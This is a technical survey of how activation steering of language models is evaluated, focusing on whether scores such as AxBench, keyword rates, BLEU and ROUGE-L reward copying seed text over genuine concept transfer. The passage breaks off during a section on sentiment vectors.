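# Copying and concept transfer in evaluations of language model steering

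## How models are steered and how the results are scored

Activation steering controls what a language model writes by changing the numbers the model computes as it generates text, without changing its weights or the prompt. Researchers use it to push a model towards a topic, a tone or a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. They usually build the intervention from very little data, such as a few dozen example texts, one pair of sentences or sometimes a single word. An intervention's seed data is everything used to build it, including any word list or written description of the concept.

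The seed data make it hard to measure whether steering worked. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards weddings using seed data that contain the word "bride", and the model then writes about a bride. The intervention may have shifted the model towards the whole concept, which is concept transfer. In that case, the model should also mention vows, caterers and speeches, even though none of them appears in the seed data. Alternatively, the intervention may only have made the word "bride" more likely, which is lexical reproduction. The output can score highly in either case.

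### Adding a vector to the activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position (1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an older model used in several steering experiments). Each layer computes an update from the activations and adds it to them.

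Steering interrupts this process at one or more layers and adds a fixed list of numbers of the same length:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at some position, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. Every later layer then computes on the altered activations. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the common practice of adding v at every token the model generates.

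α has no natural value, so researchers search for one. Im and Li tried six multipliers between 0.5 and 3 and kept whichever did best on a validation set. Too small an α has no effect, and too large an α makes the text incoherent. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed the latter in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, using a wedding vector on GPT-2-XL. At a strength of 100, the model produced the fragment "I don't know what i n the being of it". They report that strengths below 15 are typical. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists degraded text at high strength among the technique's known limits, along with vectors that stop working when the prompt changes.

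### Three ways to obtain the vector

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts current steering methods into three groups: those that need no optimisation, those that optimise an intervention directly, and those that train a second network to produce interventions.

**Difference of means.** The simplest recipe takes contrast pairs, meaning pairs of texts of which one expresses the concept and the other does not. The researcher runs both texts through the model, records the activations at some layer, subtracts, and averages over all N pairs:

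v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Im and Li prove that this average is the single vector that brings the negative activations closest to their positive partners in mean squared distance. The proof does not cover which words the model will write when steered with this vector.

The seed data are the contrast pairs, and their design determines what ends up in v. Whatever the two texts in a pair share tends to cancel. Some researchers use multiple-choice questions where the two texts differ only in the final answer letter, so there is hardly any vocabulary for v to pick up. With free text, every systematic difference survives the averaging. If "bride" occurs in most positive texts and in no negative ones, v can push the model towards that word as well as towards weddings, and the formula does not separate the two effects.

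Yang and colleagues used 72 pairs of replies per concept. The same language model wrote both replies in a pair, and both answered the same instruction. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that much of this literature builds on, used 72 positive and 72 negative examples without pairing them. It drew the negative instructions independently, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive replies while the model to be steered wrote the negative ones. The difference between the two averages can therefore also reflect the subject matter of the instructions and GPT-4o-mini's writing style.

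Turner and colleagues used only one pair, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Their method keeps a separate difference for each token position of the seed sentence, rather than averaging over positions, and adds these differences in order at the start of the user's prompt. That presumably leaves more of the particular sentence in the intervention than an average over 72 texts would.

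**Optimisation on target texts.** Instead of computing v from activations, one can search for it. Wu and colleagues include a method of this kind under the name supervised steering vector. It starts from a set of target replies and adjusts v by gradient descent to maximise

Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x; h ← h + v)

where x is the instruction, yₜ is the t-th token of the target reply and y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. In words: find the vector that makes the model most likely to write these exact replies. The seed data are the target replies and their instructions, and no negative examples are necessary. Lexical reproduction is built into this objective in a way that it isn't for a difference of means. The formula gives credit for the right token in the right place and for nothing else, so a vector that made the model recite its training replies would do extremely well on it. A vector that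 captured the concept would do well only insofar as knowing the concept helps to predict the wording.

**Vectors generated by a second model.** In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model to generate a steering vector from a description of a concept. In their best version, this model also takes as input the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, so the vector depends on the prompt. They trained it on about 16,000 concept descriptions, with 72 instructions for each. The objective was similar to the one above, training the second model to produce vectors that make the steered model assign high probability to a given target reply. After training, it can generate a vector for a new description without further examples.

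In a more modest version of the idea, Wu and colleagues first learned a vector for each of about 16,000 concepts and then fine-tuned a model to predict each vector from a description of its concept.

The seed data of such a system include both the description that the user types in, perhaps a dozen words long, and the whole training collection of descriptions and target replies. A steered reply could copy from either, so an evaluator who checks only the description will miss phrases that the network learned from thousands of training replies.

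### Four levels of copying

"Copying" covers several different things, and a check that catches one can miss the next. Take an invented seed text for the concept "weddings":

*The bride walked down the aisle in white lace while her father wept in the front row.*

Suppose someone asks the steered model what it did at the weekend. The invented replies below range from outright recitation to no copying.

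| Level | Reply | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim passage | Not much. The bride walked down the aisle in white lace while her father wept in the front row. | The whole sentence |
| Near-verbatim passage | A bride walked slowly down the aisle in white lace as her father wept in the front row. | The sentence with a few words changed |
| Repeated keywords | I did some laundry, then the bride, then lace, and on Sunday more aisle. | Three content words, and no sense |
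| Repeated template | The couple came out of the registry office in matching trainers while their friends cheered from the pavement. | The build of the sentence |
| New words | My sister and her boyfriend finally made it official. He dropped the ring, and we danced until two. | Nothing but the concept |

The keyword reply repeats the vocabulary but gives no information about a wedding. The template reply is about a wedding and shares no content word with the seed text, yet it follows the same pattern of somebody moving somewhere in certain clothes while onlookers react. A reply about a chef leaving a kitchen could follow that pattern too, and it would still be copying the seed text even though it had lost the wedding concept. A steered model may also copy a format, such as producing numbered lists because every positive example happens to be one.

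There is some evidence that prompt templates leave traces in steering vectors. Sun and colleagues compared the vectors that their network produced for different concepts and found them more similar than they expected from the concepts alone. They attributed this to shared prompt templates and linguistic structure, but did not look for templates in the steered replies.

Real replies mix these levels. Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL the opening "I went up to my friend and said" and steered it with their wedding pair. The continuation introduced an episode of something called Wedding Season and included the words "how you're supposed to talk about weddings". It is plainly about weddings, but the phrase "talk about weddings" also comes word for word from the seed sentence.

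### What a test can hold out

To test for transfer, an evaluator leaves prompts, example texts, words or a whole concept out of the seed data, then looks for the steering effect on whatever was left out.

Testing on held-out prompts is the easiest and most common check. Wu and colleagues built their vectors with instructions from one set of sources and tested them on AlpacaEval, a separate public collection of instructions. This shows that the effect does not depend on the particular questions in the seed data, but it does not rule out repetition of seed words. Methods with a fixed v apply the same vector whatever the user asks. If that vector makes "weddings" more likely after one prompt, it may well do so after an unrelated one. In the GPT-2-XL example above, the opening about a friend was new, but the model still repeated the seed phrase.

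Some ways of scoring steered replies can count copying as success. In one experiment, Turner and colleagues built a vector from the single word "weddings" and counted a reply as a success if it contained any of nine words, including "bride", "marriage" and "honeymoon". At the best layer, more than 90% of steered replies passed, against about 2% without steering. But "weddings" was also on the list, so a reply could pass by merely repeating the seed word. They also measured how the vector changed token probabilities on 500 web documents. The tokens that gained most were mainly wedding-related, which suggests that the effect extended beyond one word. But because this measurement used existing text, it doesn't show how many of the successful replies would still pass if "weddings" were removed from the list.

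An evaluator can also set aside some of the example texts and test whether the vector can be used to recognise them or makes them more probable. But new texts on an old subject tend to reuse the old vocabulary, especially when one language model wrote them all. As a baseline for recognising concepts in unseen texts, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier that only counts words. It scored 0.914 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.942 for the difference of means. Their task was detection, not steering, but a steering evaluation has the same problem if its set-aside texts largely reuse the words of the other examples, as theirs did.

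To hold out words, the evaluator looks for the concept in vocabulary that the seed data lack. With the invented seed text above, "bride", "aisle" and "lace" would no longer count, but "vows" or "ring" would. Wu and colleagues instead told GPT-4o-mini to avoid, where possible, copying words from the concept's definition into the example replies. This reduces the overlap between the definition and the examples, but the vector can still pick up a word that recurs across the 72 examples.

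Holding out whole concepts makes sense mainly for methods that train across many concepts, since a difference of means can't be computed without examples of the concept. Sun and colleagues report separate results for held-in concepts, which their network saw in training and which are tested with new prompts, and held-out concepts, whose descriptions the network never saw in training. The held-out test is much stricter, but it doesn't rule out copying, because the network reads the description at test time and a reply can repeat words from it.

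### The AxBench score

Most of the results that bear on these questions use the scoring scheme of Wu and colleagues or a close relative. A language model acting as judge (GPT-4o-mini in the original) reads each steered reply and gives three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: C for how well the reply incorporates the concept, I for how closely it relates to the instruction, and F for fluency. The AxBench score is their harmonic mean:

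O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), with O = 0 if any rating is 0

Wu and colleagues print a sample reply to a question about natural selection, which the model wrote under a prompt asking for positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The judge gave it 1 for concept, 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, O = 3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5, while their ordinary average is 1.67. A reply rated 0, 2 and 2 gets an AxBench score of zero, although its ordinary average is 1.33.

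Because the ratings are whole numbers, a single reply can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. In the original benchmark, the difference of means averaged 0.239 across the four settings, compared with 0.894 for prompting the model. Since no reply can score between 0 and 1, an average of 0.239 over individual replies means that at least three quarters of them scored zero.

The fluency rating gives some protection against the crudest copying. Wu and colleagues added it because a model can otherwise "cheat" with disconnected tokens related to the concept and the instruction. The keyword reply in the table would probably get a lower fluency rating, but the verbatim reply is fluent, so the rating doesn't penalize it. The judge receives the concept, the instruction and the reply but not the seed data, so it can't detect that a sentence was copied from that data.

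The choice of α can make this worse. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generated replies to ten instructions at 14 strengths, chose the strength that scored highest on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half. If the judge gives credit for copied phrases, this procedure will favour strengths at which the model copies a lot and remains fluent. Scores on the second half won't reveal this bias, because only the prompts are new.

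## Why counting shared words rewards copying

Some researchers score steered text by counting the words it shares with a word list or a reference text. They do this because it is cheaper than asking a language model to judge replies and gives everyone the same score, whereas ratings can change with the judge. However, a model can raise its overlap score most easily by copying the words being counted.

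### Three overlap scores and how to compute them

The keyword rate needs only a list W of words that belong to the concept. For a reply y it is

K(y) = (number of words in y that are in W) / (number of words in y)

Some evaluators count the distinct words from W instead, or merely check whether the reply contains any of them.

N-gram precision compares the reply with a reference text r. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the score is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

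pₙ = Σ min(count of g in y, count of g in r) / Σ (count of g in y)

Both sums run over the different n-grams g in the reply. The minimum stops a reply from earning credit by repeating a matching word more often than the reference does. BLEU, a standard score in machine translation, combines the precisions for runs of one to four words and penalises replies that are shorter than the reference:

BLEU = B · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4), with B = min(1, exp(1 − |r|/|y|))

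where |y| and |r| are the lengths in words.

ROUGE-L allows gaps. It looks for the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order. If that list has L words, then in the common version of the score

ROUGE-L = 2L / (|y| + |r|)

The table gives these scores for the invented wedding replies above. The reference is the seed sentence, "The bride walked down the aisle in white lace while her father wept in the front row", and W contains "bride", "aisle" and "lace".

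| Reply | Keyword rate | Matching words (p₁) | Matching word pairs (p₂) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim passage | 0.158 | 0.895 | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Near-verbatim passage | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.706 | 0.857 |
| Repeated keywords | 0.214 | 0.286 | 0.077 | 0.194 |
| Repeated template | 0 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.286 |
| New words | 0 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.114 |

The near-verbatim reply ("A bride walked slowly down the aisle...") has 18 words, and all but "a", "slowly" and "as" occur in the seed sentence, so p₁ = 15/18. Those 15 words appear in the same order, so its ROUGE-L is 30/35. Its BLEU score is 0.63. The freshly worded reply about the sister who "finally made it official" is just as much about a wedding and also has 18 words, but it shares only "her" and "the" with the seed sentence. Its ROUGE-L is 4/35 and its BLEU score is 0.

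The keyword rate ranks the nonsense reply highest, above outright recitation, because its three listed words make up a larger share of a short text. The template reply shares no content words with the seed sentence, but ROUGE-L scores it more than twice as high as the fresh reply because "the", "in" and "while" appear in the same order as in the seed sentence.

Using a reference from outside the seed data reduces the advantage of copying but doesn't remove it. An example is a second invented sentence, *The bride wore her grandmother's lace and cried all the way down the aisle.* Against this reference, the near-verbatim reply has a ROUGE-L of 0.25 and the fresh one 0.125. Texts about weddings tend to use the same few obvious words, so a model that recites one such text will share words with the others. Overlap scores are a poor measure of concept expression, but they are useful for tasks such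 as testing whether a vector can make a model recite a given sentence or flagging copied replies.

### Steering from a word list

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced a method, PPLM, whose seed data for a topic are nothing but a list of words. At every step of generation, PPLM adjusts the activations that the model has stored for the preceding tokens, in the direction that increases

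log p(a|x) = log Σᵢ p(wᵢ)

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the next token is the i-th listed word. Apart from additional terms that keep the text close to what the unsteered model would write, the goal is entirely lexical: make some listed word come next.

Even so, steering also affected words outside the list. In a sample steered towards science, the model wrote about a "question" that had puzzled "philosophers" before it used "laws", the first word from the list. Dathathri and colleagues highlighted such related words in their printed samples but did not compute a score from them. They measured topic relevance only with human annotators, who compared pairs of texts without knowing which method had produced them. The annotators judged 11.1% of the unsteered GPT-2 texts to be on topic, and 46.9% of the steered ones. When the researchers generated several steered texts and kept the one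 with the highest likelihood for the listed words, the figure rose to 51.7%.

For comparison, Dathathri and colleagues also tried weighted decoding, which leaves the activations alone and multiplies the probability of each listed word (by 11, in their version) before the model picks the next token. Annotators judged 35.7% of these texts to be on topic, compared with 47.8% for PPLM in the same pairing. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing activations shifts meaning more effectively than changing output probabilities directly, since boosting listed words does nothing for related words outside the list. The votes fit this explanation, but annotators didn't record which words persuaded them, so we can't tell from the votes how much of PPLM's own gain came from the list.

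### FUDGE and the held-out word list

Yang and Klein (2021) reused the same word lists in *FUDGE* and wanted an automatic score to go with the human ratings. They rejected the rate of seed words because a model could score well by repeating the words it had been given without generalising to the topic behind them, which is the problem of lexical reproduction.

They instead counted words that the steering method had never received. They used GloVe, a public collection of word vectors in which words with similar patterns of use lie close together. Closeness means cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For each seed word, they took the nearest GloVe word that neither contains any seed word nor is contained in one. This rules out "planets" if "planet" is on the list. The success score is the average number of distinct words from this held-out set per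 output.

FUDGE itself changes output probabilities rather than activations, so it is not steering in the sense used here, although the evaluation problem is the same. A small separate network estimates, for each candidate next token, how likely each listed word is to occur anywhere in the rest of the text. FUDGE then adds

(λ/N) Σⱼ log P(wⱼ appears later | text so far plus the candidate)

to the candidate's log-probability, where N is the length of the list and λ = 4. In one sample on space, FUDGE wrote of a "mysterious ship", with "ship" nowhere on the list. Yang and Klein explain that the phrase leads easily to "Earth", which is on it.

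The test covered seven topics (space, politics, military, legal, science, religion and computers) and 20 neutral openings such as "The issue focused on". Each method generated three 80-token texts for every combination of topic and opening, which made 420 texts per method. Crowd workers then compared FUDGE with each of the other methods, with three workers per pair of texts. They marked which text was more on topic, with "both" and "neither" as options, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

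| Method | Held-out words per text | Distinct word pairs | Marked on topic | FUDGE in the same pairing | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 4.11 |
| Weighted decoding | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 3.95 |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 4.05 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.78 | | 4.16 to 4.30 |

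"Distinct word pairs" is the number of different word pairs in a method's texts on a topic, divided by the total number of words. Weighted decoding has by far the lowest value because it often just repeated the listed words. In one printed text on politics, almost every word after a certain point is "imports".

Weighted decoding produced a less obvious failure on the military topic. The text reads as a satisfied customer's review of some company, but it contains "company", "mine", "major", "service", "staff", "leave" and "peace", which are all on the military word list. A keyword count would therefore be strong evidence of success, but the text correctly scores zero on the held-out list.

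The best demonstration that a seed-word score rewards copying comes from the way Yang and Klein tuned their methods. They used a separate list of fantasy words ("dragon", "vampire", "witch") and 60 texts per setting, and in this preliminary step they did score by the seed words themselves. As they increased the boost that weighted decoding gives to listed words, the results were:

| Boost | Seed-word score | Distinct word pairs | Grammar | Perplexity |
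|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 34.7 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 14.5 |
| 32 | 2.35 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 7.5 |

FUDGE scored 0.28 on the seed-word count at the setting Yang and Klein chose. Weighted decoding at its strongest setting scored more than eight times as high, but its text had hardly any variety. If Yang and Klein had judged by the seed-word count alone, they should have preferred weighted decoding.

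Perplexity would have been misleading too. It measures how improbable the text is under a second language model, and lower values normally indicate more fluent text. But text that repeats one word is very predictable, so perplexity falls as the text gets worse. The grammar classifier and the count of distinct word pairs both detected the collapse. The sample is small and covers one topic, but the effect is so large that this hardly matters.

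### What the word list and the human raters miss

On held-out words, weighted decoding did worse than no steering (0.14 against 0.22), but human raters marked its text on topic three times as often as the unsteered model's (0.49 against 0.16), and slightly more often than PPLM's. Raters saw each method's text paired with one from FUDGE, and their opinion of one text can depend on the text beside it. However, FUDGE's own share of on-topic ratings stayed between 0.74 and 0.78 across the pairings, so this effect can't explain much of the gap between weighted decoding and the unsteered model.

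The raters probably gave credit for repetition. A rater who sees "tax" and "imports" over and over may reasonably mark a text as being about politics and then give it a low fluency rating, which matches the averages. Dathathri and colleagues tested a milder version of weighted decoding that multiplied the probability of listed words by 11. Yang and Klein's boost of 4 multiplies it by e⁴, or about 55, before rescaling. The milder version fits the pattern, with a lower on-topic share (35.7%) and much better fluency (3.48). The two studies used different raters and counted their votes differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

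The held-out list has the opposite problem of missing text that is on topic. FUDGE's texts averaged 0.59 held-out words each, so at most 59% of them can have contained any, but raters marked about three quarters of them as on topic. For example, the sample about the mysterious ship later describes an interstellar expedition, a plan to colonise outer space and a city on Mars, but only "interstellar" is on the held-out list.

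The list also contains words that have little to do with the topic. GloVe has a single vector for each spelling, so a seed word with several meanings can add a neighbour related to the wrong meaning. Yang and Klein mention "actress", which got onto the space list as the neighbour of "star". Their printed lists also include "pants" and "restaurant" for legal, and "cake" and "taxi" for computers. The religion list contains "TransCanada" and "him", and since the score ignores capital letters, any text on religion that mentions a man has a fair chance of scoring a point. Words like these may account for part of the unsteered model's score of 0.22. They may also help explain why weighted decoding scored lower, because a text that contains "imports" sixty times has little room for ordinary words that happen to be on a list.

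The spelling condition also fails to exclude some variants of the seed words. It blocks "planets" but allows "galaxies", because "galaxy" is not a substring of "galaxies". "Armies", "enemies", "felonies" and "theories" passed for the same reason, as did British spellings such as "armour" and "authorisation". A model can therefore score by making its seed words plural, even on a list meant to exclude repetition. Reducing all words to their stems before comparing them would remove most of these cases, and a person could delete the stray neighbours in an afternoon.

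A harder limitation is that, even with a good list, a method can produce more held-out words without representing the topic as such. FUDGE's objective refers only to seed words, but it produced more held-out words because they tend to occur in text leading up to a seed word. That counts as concept transfer in the sense used here, since the method never received those words. But "interstellar" and "Earth" often appear together in ordinary text, and a method can exploit this. The score shows that the effect has spread beyond the list, but other measures are needed to determine how far it has spread and whether the resulting sentences make sense.

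### Word counts in activation steering

The wedding experiment of Turner and colleagues has the same problem, because its nine-word list included the seed word itself. Using 200 continuations of 40 tokens from a single opening, they plotted the share of texts with at least one listed word and the average number of listed words per text for each layer where they could add the vector. The vector already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and became less effective at later layers.

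An evaluator should be cautious about an effect at the first layer. The model has done hardly any processing at that point, so the vector is still close to the model's raw representation of the word "weddings", and adding it is similar to adding the word to the prompt. The model might well respond by talking about brides, or it might just repeat "weddings". Reporting the nine words separately would have distinguished these two outcomes.

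The word list also affected another test, in which Turner and colleagues measured whether the vector improved the model's predictions on existing web text about weddings. Perplexity fell by 12.5% on wedding-related sentences and by only 0.6% on the rest. However, they had identified the wedding-related documents by searching for the nine words on the list, so a vector that only made those words more likely would also have improved the predictions. The result does show that the effect depends on context, since a vector that made talk of weddings more likely everywhere would have worsened predictions on the unrelated sentences.

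For other topics, they used GPT-3.5 instead of word lists to judge whether each text was about the topic. The gains were much smaller, between 5 and 20% for all topics but "art", where steering failed. Word counting may have inflated the wedding result, which exceeded 90%, but the two experiments also differ in topic, strength and probably opening. Scoring the same existing texts both ways would take little effort, but nobody seems to have done it.

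### Overlap with a person's own writing

Recent steering research still uses overlap scores, at least for personalised writing. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a vector for each user from the user's own texts. For each text, they had GPT-3.5 write a generic reply to the same input, such as a headline for the same news article. The vector is the difference of means between the user's versions and the generic ones, which is meant to cancel the content and leave the style.

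They then steered Llama-2-7B-chat on new inputs and compared its output with what the user had really written, by ROUGE-L and METEOR. METEOR is a related score that can also give credit for word stems and synonyms. These are some of the ROUGE-L results:

| Task | Unsteered | Past texts in the prompt | Fine-tuned per user | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.2056 | 0.2035 | 0.2038 | 0.2060 |
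| Reviews | 0.1380 | 0.1391 | 0.1364 | 0.1448 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.1086 | 0.0919 | 0.1100 | 0.1366 |
| Rewritten tweets | 0.2506 | 0.2571 | 0.2341 | 0.2827 |

This measure deserves to be taken more seriously than a count of seed words. The reference text is new, and favourite words and phrases are part of how somebody writes, so the user wants some of them reproduced. The second column is also evidence that copying doesn't explain everything. A model with the user's past texts in its prompt can copy from them freely, yet it did worse than the unsteered model on abstracts and titles. Zhang and colleagues also found that a negative strength pushed the scores below those of the unsteered model, so the direction is related to the user's writing.

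ROUGE-L scores do not show whether a vector has captured a user's style or the content of their texts. Zhang and colleagues object to earlier methods because a user's texts mix content with style, but ROUGE-L mixes them too. If a user reviews mostly kitchen equipment, a vector that makes "pan" and "handle" more likely will increase the overlap with the next review. The subtraction does not remove a user's favourite subject if the generic reply leaves it out.

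Shortening a reply can also raise the score. Suppose the user's title has 10 words and the model's has 30, with 4 words in common in the same order. ROUGE-L is then 8/40, or 0.20. Cutting the model's title to 12 words while keeping the same 4 raises the score to 8/22, or 0.36. A chat model that learns to write terse titles could gain a lot this way, and steering helped most on titles. Comparing each reply with the user's old texts and reporting its length would make it possible to separate these explanations.

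*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) computes a separate vector for each cluster of example texts, again by subtracting activations for the model's own reply, and describes the subtraction as removing shared semantic content. Here too, content that appears only in the user's text is not shared, so the subtraction would not remove it. Some researchers use human evaluation, as in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), while the AxBench line of work relies on LLM judges. Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026 is mixed and depends a good deal on whether a benchmark comes with reference texts.

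Word overlap is easier to defend as a measure when the input determines most of the content. Yang and Klein used BLEU when they made Spanish-to-English translations more formal. Their method, FUDGE, raised the average formality rating from 0.41 to 0.48 and barely changed BLEU, which went from 22.03 to 22.18 on a scale up to 100. A second system, which translated first and then rewrote the result in a formal style, reached a formality of 0.97, but its BLEU score fell to 9.63 because it had lost much of the meaning. BLEU worked as a check on meaning here because a sentence has far fewer good translations than an instruction to write about weddings has good responses.

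### A baseline that only copies

Researchers in style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning, tested whether their scores reward copying by scoring a system that only copies. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) surveyed 23 papers and found that 15 used n-gram scores such as BLEU to check whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning. It replaced these scores with a similarity score based on learned representations of word pieces, and added classifiers for style and fluency.

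Better components did not solve the problem. Krishna and colleagues built a deliberately useless system which, for making informal sentences formal and the reverse, returned the input unchanged 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence from a collection in the target style. They compared it with two serious systems from 2019 and 2020:

| System | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Combined after averaging | Combined per sentence |
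|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copy or retrieve at random | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| 2019 system | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| 2020 system | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |

The useless system comes out narrowly ahead when the evaluator averages each score over all sentences and then takes the geometric mean of the three averages. Its copied inputs supply the similarity and its retrieved sentences supply the style, although almost no single sentence has both. On a second dataset, with Shakespeare's English and modern English, it beat one of the two systems by the same method. The remedy that Krishna and colleagues propose is to multiply the three scores for each sentence x before averaging over the test set X:

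J = (1/|X|) Σₓ style(x) · similarity(x) · fluency(x)

On this measure the useless system falls far behind both of the others.

Retrieving a random sentence in the target style is like steering a model that then recites its seed data. The AxBench score combines the ratings for each reply, so a method can't succeed by reciting the concept in some replies and only answering the instruction in others. However, a single reply can still earn a good score by doing a little of each. Steering researchers could measure this effect with the same baseline, by answering every test instruction with a randomly chosen seed text and scoring the results. A fluent seed text would presumably get 2 for both concept and fluency. If the judge rates its relation to the instruction 0, the reply scores 0, but a lenient rating of 1 would raise the score to 1.5 out of 2.

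## Whether a steering vector can store its training text

A steered model can recite its seed data only if the steering vector holds enough information to distinguish that text from everything else the model could write. A single vector holds enough for short texts. Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) showed this in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* for the LSTM, an older type of language model that stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. They added one vector to that memory at every step and searched for the vector that made a chosen sentence most likely. With their largest model, these vectors recovered at least 99% of the tokens in a sample of 100 news sentences.

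### Vectors that reproduce one sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 activations per token position. For each target sentence, they started from a random vector z and adjusted it by gradient descent for up to 500 steps to maximize the sentence's probability. The supervised steering vector in AxBench is trained with the same objective, but on 72 target texts instead of one, and with instructions.

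To test a vector, they gave the model only a marker for the start of a sentence, added z to the activations and took the most probable token at each step. They scored the output against the target sentence using BLEU-4, the BLEU score described above, on a scale up to 100. They smoothed the score so that a short sentence without a matching run of four words doesn't automatically get 0. BLEU's tendency to reward copying isn't a problem here, because copying was the aim.

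The test set had 256 sentences of 5 to 128 words from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. A layer of GPT-2 consists of a self-attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. Subramani and colleagues tried adding z after either step in every layer:

| Where they added z | BLEU-4, z added at every token | BLEU-4, z added at the first token only |
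|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 33.99 | |
| First layer, after self-attention | 33.25 | |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after feed-forward | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.72 |
| Last layer, after feed-forward | 6.29 | |
| Just before the output step | 6.72 | |

A vector added at the output step fails to reproduce the sentence because it gives each token in the vocabulary the same bonus at every position, whatever the text so far, much as weighted decoding does with its listed words. That can make the model repeat "bride", but it can't make "bride" come second and "aisle" sixth. To recite a sentence, the model needs layers after the injection point that turn the constant vector into a different effect on the output at each position. Subramani and colleagues similarly explain the failure by saying that the model has very little capacity left above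 the injection point.

Adding z only at the first token works almost as well as adding it throughout, presumably because self-attention makes it available to later positions. An evaluator therefore can't rule out recitation just because the steering stopped after the first token.

Subramani and colleagues tested each vector only on the sentence they had trained it on, from the same empty prompt. A BLEU score of 100 on this test shows that the vector can store a sentence, but the test doesn't measure control over a concept.

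### How much the vector stores and how much the model fills in

Storage capacity depends on the size of the vector. When Subramani and colleagues restricted z to 192 dimensions, BLEU-4 fell to 43.43, compared with 83.29 at 384 dimensions and 93.93 at 576. They also point out that a vector of 768 numbers takes up 1,536 bytes at 16-bit precision, while a text of 128 words takes about 896 bytes. The vector has more than enough room for the text, which makes perfect recovery less surprising.

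They then asked whether the vectors merely memorise sequences. They compared recovery of sentences from books, the same sentences with their words shuffled, and gibberish made by drawing tokens at random. Recovery was best for the book sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for the gibberish. They concluded that the vectors don't just memorise text but also make use of the language model.

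That conclusion is right, but a later experiment suggests why it's easy to read too much into it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised a vector that goes in front of the text as an extra input token. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens from novels, but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector removed about 4,866 bits of uncertainty about the text for the novels and 4,541 for the random words. So it supplied about the same amount of information in both cases, and the model could predict more of the rest when the text was ordinary prose.

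If GPT-2 works the same way, the gap between books and gibberish shows that prose is easier to predict, not that the vector holds the meaning of the sentence. A vector for the invented wedding sentence might contain only the details that the model couldn't predict, such as the lace and the front row.

These capacities don't carry over directly to steering. Kuratov and colleagues trained input vectors, and they gave the model the correct preceding text when scoring each token, so one mistake couldn't affect later tokens. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports perfect reconstruction of sequences of about 200 tokens from one optimised vector in the same model. In GPT-2, Subramani and colleagues reached a BLEU-4 of 81.7 with one vector at the input and 100 with one inside the layers, so the limit for steering vectors could be higher.

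There is some evidence that sentence vectors reflect meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the cosine similarity between the two sentence vectors had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.43 for averaged GloVe word vectors. But more careful ways of averaging word vectors do much better than either, even though they ignore word order (a linear correlation of about 0.72, against 0.51 for the sentence vectors). Much of the similarity people see in these pairs can therefore come from shared or related words, so the test can't be used to tell whether a sentence vector stores meaning or only vocabulary.

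### Sentiment from the differences between sentence vectors

Subramani and colleagues also used the sentence vectors to build something closer to concept steering. They took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, found a vector for each, and averaged within each group. To turn a new positive sentence negative, they first found the vector that reproduces it and then added the difference:

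ẑ = z + λ (mean of negative vectors − mean of positive vectors)

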